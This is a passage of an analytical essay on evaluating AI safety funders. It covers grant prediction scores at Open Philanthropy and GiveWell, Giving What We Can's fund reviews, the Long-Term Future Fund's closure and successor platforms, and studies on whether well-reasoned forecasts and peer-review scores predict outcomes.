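Investigators also scored their own predictions, usually because they were the grantee's main contact and the only people who could easily find out what had happened. Prieto warns that they may have picked easy events or given themselves the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous ones, perhaps without noticing.

The 487 overdue predictions are another problem because they are not a random sample. Many belonged to active grants, and investigators normally scored those only when writing up a renewal. Grants up for renewal could well be healthier than the rest. But even if the overdue predictions did no better than always predicting 50%, the overall Brier score would rise only to 0.230. They would have to average 0.30 to eliminate the overall advantage over always predicting 50%.

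Each write-up contains several predictions, and a single event, such as a grantee's director resigning, may cause several to fail. The 743 results are therefore weaker evidence than 743 independent ones. Prieto also formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data and describes the analysis as "narrative speculations", so the explanation for long-range accuracy in particular needs testing on new data.

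### Doubts inside Open Philanthropy

In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), his slides for a workshop of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute the same month, Prieto also reported that accuracy did not seem to be improving over time, although one reason for making forecasts was to get better at them. Some colleagues saw little value in writing predictions, which they thought had little connection to decisions. They also saw a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the events that are easiest to define precisely may not be the ones a funder cares about.

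He was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An investigator who wants a good Brier score can make easy predictions, such as that a reliable grantee will publish its annual report. Outsiders could write and score the questions instead, but they would need confidential information and long conversations with investigators, and might annoy grantees by chasing them for answers.

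Prieto tentatively suggested that investigators spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad strategic questions. In AI safety, one such question might be whether any government will, by a given year, require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. Dozens of grants can depend on the answer, and outsiders can forecast it without seeing confidential files. GiveWell (2025) tried something similar during the cuts to American foreign aid, collecting forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 professional forecasters, its own staff and the public on Metaculus. It treated the forecasts as one of many sources of information.

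A wrong strategic forecast can also damage a whole portfolio. In the 2026 discussion of *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that most forecasters seemed to be substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities. A funder who made the same error could misjudge the urgency of every AI grant it considered, and would learn little about the error by checking whether grantees had hired on time.

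Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made forecasting a separate grantmaking area in 2024. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, wrote that his team would also run the funder's internal forecasting and occasionally publish insights from it, as the funder had in 2022. The 2022 figures, from Prieto's study, still appear to be the latest, and the study is on Coefficient Giving's website with the same numbers. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about their grants.

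### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell publishes its forecasts on each grant's page, so anyone can read them before the results are known. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had been resolved. Like Open Philanthropy's staff, GiveWell's researchers were slightly overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. In the 10–20% band, for example, their average forecast was 17%, but 25% of the events happened. GiveWell calls its overall score reasonable but gives no Brier score or resolution score, so readers can't tell from the article whether GiveWell or Open Philanthropy is better at separating successes from failures.

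GiveWell thought it learned more from the forecasts it could not resolve than from those it could. Some could not be resolved because researchers had predicted the result of an analysis that GiveWell did not finish by the deadline. GiveWell also found that its staff and grantees tended to be optimistic about timelines. It planned to train researchers and repeat the exercise every year.

The forecasts for one large grant show these problems in practice. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for a programme run by the charity Evidence Action, which installs tanks of chlorine beside shared water sources in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda so that people can treat their drinking water. The grant page, *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, lists three forecasts:

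| Probability | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | By April 2023, GiveWell will estimate that the programme is at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. | Unresolved, because GiveWell did not update its estimate in time |
| 70% | By December 2022, GiveWell will have found at least one more country where the programme would be that cost-effective, with room for more than $30 million a year in total. | No |
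| 70% | By December 2023, GiveWell will have done the same with room for more than $60 million a year. | No |

The last two forecasts each score 0.49, but they overlap so much that they are little more than one mistake. All three forecasts concern what GiveWell would estimate or find. None directly predicts how many people would use the chlorine, which turned out to be the premise that mattered most.

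### Reaching the milestone and being worth the money

In its *Lookback* on the grant, published in September 2025, GiveWell found that Evidence Action had installed about 24,000 new dispensers, as planned. At the end of 2023 the charity was maintaining about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than the 51,000 GiveWell had projected. A forecast about installations would probably have come true.

Evidence Action's monitoring suggested that 5.1 million people a year were drinking water treated with its dispensers, against a forecast of 4.7 million. A separate study in Kenya then found much lower use, and a follow-up survey that tried to count every household in 69 villages supported that finding. GiveWell cut its estimate to 3.7 million people, and its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness from about seven times that of cash transfers to about five times. If an investigator had forecast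 in 2022 that at least 4.7 million people would use the dispensers, and had scored the forecast from the charity's reports, it would have counted as true.

GiveWell's original analysis had already reduced the estimated number of users by 10% in case the monitoring overstated it, so the staff had foreseen the problem but underestimated its size. Later surveys found an even larger gap. *Looking Back to Give Better*, GiveWell's summary of a June 2026 webinar, puts the number of users at roughly a third of the original estimate and reports that GiveWell had decided not to renew the funding.

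Errors of this size occur in both directions. GiveWell also looked back at its first $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays small sums to Nigerian caregivers who bring children for vaccinations. The grant reached about twice as many children as GiveWell expected and was about twice as cost-effective.

Scored predictions would have caught either error only if GiveWell had forecast the number of users and checked the answer independently. They do test whether staff have accurate beliefs about the events they chose to forecast, usually milestones such as hiring, publishing or installing. This is useful because many grant rationales depend on a grantee's ability to deliver, and the predictions can be scored years before a fund could collect enough large successes to compare its grantmakers.

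The average score also gives every prediction the same weight. As Prieto pointed out in his slides, the probability of an event has nothing to do with its importance. For the benchmark grant, whether a company uses the test matters far more than whether the researchers release it on time.

Hits-based funders should also be careful with low Brier scores, because they are easy to get when hits are rare. Suppose 5% of a fund's grants become hits, and its manager gives every new grant a 5% chance. The manager's Brier score will be about 0.05, far better than Open Philanthropy's 0.217, but the forecasts will have zero resolution, so they won't help a donor decide which grants to make. Anyone comparing two grantmakers by their scores would need to give them the same questions.

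Even perfect resolution on milestones would not show whether the main premise of many AI safety grants is true. If the Berkeley centre reached $2 million a year and a good reputation, Open Philanthropy would know that it could judge a new academic centre's prospects. It would still have to decide whether the centre's research made dangerous AI less likely, and whether another use of the $5.5 million would have done more.

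## What have reviews of AI safety funders' reasoning found?

A donor cannot judge the main argument for a grant from scored predictions, so someone has to read the argument, which outsiders rarely get to do. Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, carried out the closest thing to a process audit of AI safety funders in 2023. It examined the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund of Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. Both funds tried to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, and AI made up a larger share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants than of the Emerging Challenges Fund's.

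### How Giving What We Can worked

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes how the researchers decided which funds to recommend and which to trust with money from their own donors. They began with a general list of questions and asked each organisation for documents. They then picked the few questions whose answers would decide the recommendation, sent these to the organisation for comment, and sometimes changed them in response. After that they investigated until they felt able to justify a decision.

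Agreeing on the questions with a fund in advance makes it harder for reviewers to invent a criterion after seeing something they dislike, and lets the fund correct misunderstandings early. But it also gives the fund some influence over its own review. The reviewers did not use a rubric because they preferred to concentrate on whatever seemed most likely to change their decision about each organisation.

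The reviewers spent about ten researcher-days, or 80 hours, on each review, and much of that went on planning, internal discussion and correspondence. If checking a premise took an hour, checking four premises from each of 25 grants would take 100 hours, so they would not have had time for a full premise check.

In the same round, Giving What We Can decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations because the evaluator's process did not do enough to measure how much good an extra dollar would do. Giving What We Can also abandoned a review of the Happier Lives Institute when finishing it no longer seemed worthwhile.

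### Inside Longview's files

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, reports that the reviewers saw almost the whole case for several of the fund's grants. For the others, they saw only what Longview told donors, which generally left out some of what its staff had considered. Longview also gave them some or all of the reasoning behind six further grants or investigations from its other work, along with internal guidance and an annotated list of its advisers. Longview anonymised some key considerations because they were sensitive.

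Only one of these cases was a project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then rejected, so the reviewers learned a good deal about why Longview approves grants but almost nothing about whether it rejects strong projects. Nothing suggests that the cases were chosen at random.

The first of two grants Townsend describes in detail was for a technical project that another funder had referred to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom the reviewers thought among the best-qualified people for the job, and talked to the project's previous funder. Longview's staff also worked out what would happen without the money and made some of the funding depend on the first year's performance. The reviewers looked hard for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found nothing significant. However, they had no direct experience of the technical area and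 had to defer to Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

The reviewers could therefore judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but not whether the premises were true. For the imaginary benchmark grant, they would have confirmed that the grant made sense if no AI company was building a rival benchmark, but they would not have found the rival's announcement.

Longview had made the second grant several years earlier to an organisation that the reviewers already knew. Longview's staff had discussed possible conflicts of interest and written out the case against the grant. However, their notes on the people they were backing contained no negative points, which the reviewers saw as a lack of even-handedness. The staff had also forecast some key figures for the grantee but had not later checked all of them. The reviewers did so using public information and found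 that the grantee had met or exceeded the forecasts.

This is the review's best evidence that Longview's reasoning matched later events, but it comes from one grant. The reviewers were also familiar with the grantee. They may have already known it was doing well when they read Longview's reasons, so outcome bias could have affected their judgment.

Longview's records were uneven. Forecasts were optional, and staff checked them only when a grant came up for renewal. In at least one case, staff had hardly discussed how large the grant should be. Larger grants tended to have fuller write-ups, which is a sensible use of staff time, but the reviewers could not tell whether a short write-up meant that Longview had thought less about a grant or only shared less.

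The fund's public reports would have misled an auditor about Longview's reasoning. In almost every case where the reviewers could read the internal reasoning, Longview had considered the grant's possible harms or the arguments against making it, but the public reports mentioned neither. Giving What We Can was largely responsible for these omissions because it wrote the reports.

That was one of several conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can was evaluating a fund that it had proposed in 2022 because it believed in the idea. It had also asked Longview to run the fund, and it handled the fund's communications until partway through the evaluation. Both organisations belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend discloses all this, and staff from two other organisations that advise donors commented on a draft.

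### Two recommendations and one complaint

Giving What We Can recommended both funds and planned to split its own catastrophic risk fund's budget equally between them. It thought the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but told the fund to improve the "quantity, diversity, and quality" of its recorded reasoning and to answer applicants faster. The reviewers attributed these problems mainly to a large rise in applications, which the managers were struggling to handle.

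Townsend thought that Longview's processes needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but he warned that this did not mean Longview made better grants. Longview made fewer and larger grants, so it could spend longer on each. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small ones, often to individuals, and its money was more likely to go to projects that nobody else would have supported. A poorly documented grant to such a project may do more good than a well-argued grant to one that another funder would have supported anyway.

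The difference in reasoning did not affect how Giving What We Can split the money. Each fund only had to be good enough, and one stated reason for recommending both was that the reviewers knew of no clearly better option for donors. A fund with mediocre reasoning could meet that condition in a field with few funds. Reviewing both funds did change one opinion. When the Emerging Challenges Fund was launched, Townsend had suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants would be more cost-effective than its typical grant, but he no longer thought so after the review.

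### A review that started from results

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) had already looked at the outcomes of grants instead. It covered those the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after they were made. Sempere briefly searched Google and two discussion websites for each grant, expecting a fifth of the effort to bring most of the value. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five categories.

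| Sempere's category | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Most of these categories compare a project with what someone expected of it, but the fund had made no formal forecasts. Sempere had to infer the expectations from the published rationales, some of which he found opaque. He had not seen the applications, and he knew that managers sometimes had information they chose not to publish. Another reader of the same rationales could have inferred higher or lower expectations and moved several grants to a different row.

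He puts the success rate at 30% to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he adds that it may mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. His counts are consistent with a much wider range. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. The share of grants would rise to 74% if the six with very little information all went well too. None of these figures shows whether the fund took enough risk, since a project can do "as well as expected" when its backers expected very little.

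The six grants with missing information received a disproportionate 36% of the money. Sempere was initially inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Reviewers who rely on quick searches will therefore tend to underrate people who do not publicise their work.

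One of Sempere's two public examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. When the fund made the grant, Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, and Sempere put the cost at roughly seven cents a view. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which is hard to measure. Those effects were the main premise of the grant, and the view count doesn't measure them.

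Sempere's other example, a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow, was harder to assess without reading Russian. He relied on the organiser, who told him the grant had kept the centre alive until 2020 and that it now ran 8 to 12 online events a week. He thought the case for the centre was much the same as three years earlier, and judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

Sempere's most useful observation is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to do significantly better, since a fund can check this before paying. In reply to a reader, he also suggested that the less successful researchers had less well-defined plans, but he admitted that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. To avoid this possible hindsight bias, someone who does not know the results could rate how clear each plan was from the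 application and the managers' notes, and Sempere could then compare those ratings with what happened.

He kept his grant-by-grant assessments private to spare the grantees. Some of the fund's managers read the assessments and found them at least somewhat useful. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done something similar.

### The video game and Helena

Critics have also started from individual grants that looked odd. In 2024, one questioned a $100,000 Long-Term Future Fund grant for a video game and claimed to have found many worse cases, mainly online creators who produced very little while funded, people who needed large sums to change careers, and independent researchers who had not yet published a paper. These are complaints about results, and a fund that expects most of its grants to fail can answer that some failures like these are inevitable.

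A manager at the fund replied that grants for this sort of speculative advocacy had rarely worked out, although the fund had made few of them, and that there were now much more cost-effective things to support. But the fund had paid for the game when AI safety had far more money and fewer promising projects, the manager said, so a project did not have to be as good to get funded. The manager wondered whether the fund should mention this in its public list of grants, and offered to ask the person who had investigated the grant to explain the reasoning.

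A full decision record, unlike an explanation given in 2024, would have shown whether the investigator originally expected the game to fail. If the investigator had given it a 10% chance of reaching a large audience, its failure would not be very surprising, and the argument could move on to whether reaching that audience was worth $1 million, the break-even value for a $100,000 grant at those odds. The record would also have listed the projects the fund turned down to pay for the game.

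A record for judging funders' reasoning would need to state how good a project had to be to get funded at the time, which the benchmark record does not. This standard can change quickly. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) reports that an unexpected donation of about $715,000 during that round led the fund to reopen applications for two weeks. By comparison, all 28 grants in the two rounds that Sempere looked at totaled about $1 million. The fund could reasonably reject a proposal when money is short and accept the same one when it has more, so a reviewer who doesn't know how much money was available may think the managers inconsistent.

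A record would have let reviewers judge one investigator's thinking separately from the policy of lowering the standard when money was plentiful. No record could have settled whether that policy was wise, since the managers could have saved some of the money for later.

The manager agreed that the fund should publish more reviews of its past grants. The fund had already commissioned some work of this kind and been unhappy with the results.

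Open Philanthropy faced similar questions about a grant to Helena for work on health security. A critic pointed to Helena's lack of prior expertise and also alleged misrepresentation. A defender replied that Open Philanthropy openly practises hits-based giving, so a lack of expertise need not rule out a grant. Another participant answered that even hits-based funders need specific reasons to think a particular grant could achieve a great deal. The critic could find no such reason apart from the subject area, where other groups also worked. The defender conceded that hits-based giving did not answer the strongest objection.

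The critic accepted that some of this was subjective and mainly asked for more detail. A complete record would have supplied much of that detail. It would have listed the options considered, including any groups Open Philanthropy had compared with Helena, and the premises, including what Open Philanthropy believed about Helena's abilities and whom it had asked. A checker could then have tested the alleged misrepresentation like any other premise.

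The two funders probably had different problems. Open Philanthropy's internal write-up may have answered many of the questions about Helena, but outsiders could not read it. An auditor with private access could have reported whether the funder had considered the objections. At the Long-Term Future Fund, Giving What We Can had already found the recorded reasoning inadequate, and an auditor might have found little to read.

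### The fund closes

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth nearly $35 million. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, describes its track record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". Its successor has a different name, he explains, because a new team using the old one would start with a reputation it had not earned.

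In *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can also tells donors that its 2023 recommendation does not carry over to the successor fund, because the new fund has different managers and a slightly different remit. If this is right, the findings of an audit of a fund's reasoning process no longer apply once its managers leave.

Good records would reduce the loss, as the experiments with software students in Rome suggest, but Parikh's account suggests that some of the judgement would have been hard to write down. The fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations and only a minority on grants. He thinks full-time grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of experience.

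He also says that some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to policy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time he found himself limiting what he would consider to suit the charity. A reviewer who read one of the resulting refusals might assume that the managers had doubted the project itself, so a decision record needs to show when a fund says no for reasons unrelated to merit.

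The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has full-time managers and will mostly make grants below $150,000. It has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by subject, size and assessed impact, with representative accounts of what it funded and why. The first is due before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can intends to evaluate the fund once it has a track record, most likely in early 2027.

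By then the fund will be about half a year old. It started with roughly $1 million, enough for about twenty grants of $50,000. That is far too few to judge the managers by results, so the evaluators will have to rely on the managers' reasoning. The promised accounts will help, but the fund will choose which grants are representative, so the evaluators will also need the internal files and a sample of rejected applications.

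Giving What We Can already counts it in the new fund's favour that the outgoing managers gave the fund that first million instead of distributing the money themselves. Parikh's main reasons were that a new fund needs money to start building a record, and that early-stage applicants should still have somewhere to apply at any time. Both reasons would apply even if he had no idea how good the fund's decisions would be.

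### Evaluators who compete for donors

The outgoing managers set aside the other three-quarters of their remaining money, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, started in 2026. Evaluators on the platform rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to support the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka plans a round every three months. He expected the first to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and the platform has now settled that round's grants.

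In his launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka writes that evaluators are "strongly encouraged, but not required" to explain their rankings. They can also comment on each other's assessments and record their debates. Donors can read or watch these before deciding whom to trust, and Habryka suggests that a donor who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators spend about ten hours doing so. In later rounds, evaluators will be able to see earlier comments on an applicant if the commenters made them widely visible. Evaluators may use a pseudonym, which others can follow from round to round.

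An auditor could learn a lot from such an archive because it records disagreements as they happen. But each evaluator decides who can see their assessments and may submit only a ranking, which nobody can score for calibration.

Habryka deliberately asks for less structure than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier programme that used the same method of combining rankings. In the discussion below his announcement, someone who helps run that fund explained that its evaluators have to write some kind of note on each proposal they assess. The fund also uses AI to suggest improvements to the notes, based on a checklist of seven features that made past notes useful. Habryka wanted to give evaluators more freedom in how they use AI.

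Payment may influence what evaluators write. They receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, and donors are more likely to follow someone whose reasons they can read. This encourages evaluators to write down their reasons, but it may also encourage them to sound more certain than they are. The main protection is that rival evaluators can read many of the same assessments and object.

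The platform also gives some people feedback on their decisions within about three months. A donor can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If this person gives a project $10,000 and the other participants decide in the next round that it should get $40,000, the $10,000 goes back into the person's budget and the project receives the remaining $30,000. If the project gets nothing in the round, the person has $10,000 less to give away, although donors may refund part of the money when a project narrowly misses out.

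Peers judge the decision long before anyone can see the project's impact. They may have good judgement, but they may also share the same blind spots. Someone who supports already popular projects will reliably get the money back, while someone who backs an unfashionable idea may use up the budget, even if the idea proves successful ten years later.

A reader of Parikh's announcement pointed out that many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. Lightcone waived its usual 5% in fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution, which would have been about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million Habryka expected from the fund. This removes a financial conflict of interest, but not a personal one. The reader thought such conflicts were inevitable in such a small field and acceptable as long as people recognise them. A decision record can at least list them,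 as the benchmark record does in its first entry.

Small donors cannot inspect any of this material. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator for the first round, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the platform welcomes anyone who is giving away at least $100,000 in 2026 and whom it trusts to respect confidentiality. Longview's private *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and Longview offers the fund's first report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000.

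Manifund, a website where chosen individuals ("regrantors") give away other people's money, has taken a more open approach. Its *Where regrantors give* lists all 331 grants that 22 regrantors have made, worth $5.1 million in total, with their reasoning. The average grant is about $15,000, so the list covers decisions that a larger funder might not have spent an hour on. Reviewers can check these decisions even if they have no money to give.

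## Do better-reasoned decisions produce better results?

Some regrantors on Manifund's list argue for their grants much better than others. This should affect where a donor sends money only if well-argued grants tend to do more good. Psychologists would call this a question of validity. A test is valid for a purpose if its scores correlate with what it is meant to predict. For example, a driving test is valid if people who do well on it have fewer accidents.

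A direct test of process audits would compare the grades they gave many AI safety grants with what those grants eventually achieved. That would take as long, and need as many grants, as judging the grants by their results. Forecasting, science funding and venture capital offer quicker but less direct tests, because people in those fields have recorded their reasons or scores and the results can be counted.

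Most of these studies report a correlation, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so the typical correlation in these studies, 0.2, corresponds to 4%.

### What accurate forecasters write

IARPA, a U.S. intelligence research agency, has run tournaments in which people forecast world events and explain their forecasts. One 2019 question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017. The second forecaster used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen.

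Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained software to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. They also measured dialectical complexity, roughly how far a writer weighs conflicting views. Among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament, the correlations with accuracy were 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. In an earlier and larger tournament, with 1,948 yearly records, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Explanation length also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly.

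In the last year of the earlier tournament, forecasters could tick a box if they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's analysis of what they had written. An auditor would therefore do better to look for the reasoning in the record than to ask grantmakers whether they followed good practice.

Other features were less reliable signs of accuracy. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compared the 500 best forecasters on a public website with the 500 worst and found that the best expressed more uncertainty. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, tentative words such as "maybe" were associated with accuracy in 2019 but not in the larger tournament, so a reviewer who rewards hedging may only be rewarding a style of writing.

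### Grading the explanations

Language models have since made it possible to grade explanations in much larger numbers. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 55,463 explanations from the earlier tournament on sixty patterns of reasoning, each on a scale of 0 to 2. They then used a statistical procedure to combine the patterns into one score. Extreme confidence, oversimplification and ignoring past cases lowered the score. Matching the probability the forecaster had given raised it most.

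The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters with at least ten explanations in a season. The second figure is higher because averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck. A grantmaker's average grade should likewise be more informative than the grade of any one record.

GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, so Karvetski and colleagues applied the same scoring to a separate study whose questions were not resolved until summer 2025, long after that data ended. The correlations were only slightly lower. People had also rated the explanations in that study and some of those in the tournament, so their ratings can be compared with the model's.

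| Explanations | Rated by | Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a forecaster's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, explanations that people also rated | Language model | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| | People | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 2025 study | Language model | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| | People | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The tournament comparison was not quite fair, because the human raters saw only the explanation. The model's inputs also included the probability, so its score could reflect a mismatch between the two. But the human ratings more closely resemble a process audit. The raters were forecasters themselves and used a checklist that the organisers had refined over four seasons. The model's weights were fitted to tens of thousands of forecasts with known results, data that no grantmaker has.

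People in the tournament also favoured longer explanations. An explanation's length had a correlation of 0.62 with its human rating but almost none with the accuracy of the forecast. A fund's reviewers could easily make the same mistake with a long grant rationale.

Both the model and the raters were best at spotting weak work. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament forecasts into nine equal groups by the model's score. Forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd's by an average of 0.13 on the Brier scale. In the third-lowest group the gap was 0.04, and it changed little over the other six. Grant reviewers likewise agree mostly about which applications are poor. Judging reasoning would therefore give hits-based funders some help in avoiding careless grants, but much less in finding the few that will become hits.

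A forecaster's accuracy in one season predicted their accuracy in the next (correlation 0.70) better than their explanations did (0.55). If a donor can get a grantmaker's scored predictions on comparable questions, those are probably better evidence than the grantmaker's explanations. But explanations are available from the first day, before a grantmaker has had time to build a track record.

None of this shows that reasoning in a certain way makes people accurate, since able people may both forecast well and write good explanations. A donor choosing between grantmakers can still use the correlation, but a fund that hopes audits will improve its staff needs evidence about cause. The tournament provides a little. Its organisers assigned some forecasters at random to training in probability, which improved accuracy by about 0.09 standard deviations and made the recommended patterns more common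 in explanations. Other forecasters knew that the organisers would judge them on how well their explanations followed the guidelines. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) found that this made explanations about 21 words longer but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Open Philanthropy helped fund both the 2022 and the 2026 research. All of it concerns forecasts, mostly about world politics, that people could check within months. Grantmakers also have to judge how valuable a success would be, which forecasters in the tournaments were never asked to do.

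### Review scores and scientific results

Science funders have the longest records of judging proposals before anyone knows the results. Their reviewers score the proposal rather than the funder's reasoning, so they are only loosely comparable to auditors of grant decisions. But if experts could not predict which research would succeed, there would be less reason to hope that auditors could.

Two economists studied 137,215 medical research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a percentile score showing its rank among the applications its review panel considered. Grants with a score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1% and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The applicants being compared had similar publication records, experience and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something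 not obvious from a CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly earned more citations than the rest. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

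The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in the full data received 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. The sample of more than 100,000 grants is large enough to be confident that the difference is real, but someone choosing between two good proposals will hardly notice it.

The result for the very best scores is more encouraging for hits-based funders if it reflects scientific judgment, but *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that it might reflect prestige, since well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. The economists controlled for past publications and institution, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because reputation depends on more than a CV.

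### Why funded projects give a misleading answer

Both NIH analyses left out the applications that reviewers liked least, because the NIH didn't fund them and there were no results to count. This tends to make scores look less useful than they are. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) illustrate this in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* with a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots. The correlation between the test and success in training was 0.64 among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The test was equally good for both groups, but the top applicants had similar scores, so luck and other abilities explained most of the differences in their success.

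Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that manages peer review, so they had a reason to defend it, but their statistical point holds regardless. They also found that NIH staff had chosen about 15% of funded grants out of order, passing over applications with better scores. Staff presumably chose applications they had reason to think were better than their scores, which would make scores look less predictive. The NIH also negotiates changes to a project before paying, so the funded project may differ slightly from the one reviewers scored.

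An AI safety fund would have the same difficulty checking its own audits. If it refused every application that its managers couldn't make a good case for, all its grants would have fairly good rationales. Audit grades might then show almost no relationship with results, even if careful reasoning had kept out many bad projects. Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test requires funding projects chosen at random from the whole range of applications. Because hits are rare, a fund would need to make hundreds of these grants, many of them to projects it thought were poor.

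Sometimes the results of rejected work are visible too. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected, many of which were later cited. Wang compared ways of choosing which to accept if the conference had had room for 10% more papers each year. Papers chosen by the reviewers' average score earned more citations than a lottery's picks would have. Papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic did about as well as the lottery, and 7.75 percentile points worse than those chosen by average score.

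Wang's finding is weak evidence against the Long-Term Future Fund's practice of backing projects that excited one manager when the others were neutral. Wang measured average citations, while the fund was hoping for a few very large successes. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. And conference reviewers judge finished papers, while a grantmaker has to judge a plan.

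### Investors' scores

Venture capital is closer to hits-based giving, and the companies an investor rejects can raise money elsewhere, so researchers can see how they do too. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the files of one Chicago firm that considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021, examined 366 start-ups closely and invested in 114 of them. The firm's staff scored each of the 366 on team, market, product and prospects for further funding or sale, before anyone could know how the company would do.

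About 10% of all the start-ups that approached the firm or came to its attention later raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those it examined and turned down and 32% of those it backed. Jang and Kaplan conclude that the firm could pick out better start-ups, though not precisely, since two-thirds of its choices fell short of $10 million. The firm may also have improved the companies it backed, but Jang and Kaplan think its choices explain more of the difference, because many of the companies it examined and turned down also raised venture capital, and because the firm does not focus on helping companies with their operations.

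A high score for the team made the firm more likely to invest and was associated with raising at least $1 million, but not with raising more than $10 million or with survival. Scores for the product and the market were better predictors of the larger successes. AI safety funders also rely heavily on their opinion of the applicant. If the same pattern holds for them, those opinions may be better at predicting whether a project gets started than whether it ends up mattering. A reviewer could therefore check how much of a rationale is about the person and how much is about the problem.

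Jang and Kaplan cite earlier work that found no relationship between another successful venture firm's scores at the time of investment and how the companies did. That work included only companies the firm had backed, so it may have had the same weakness as the NIH studies.

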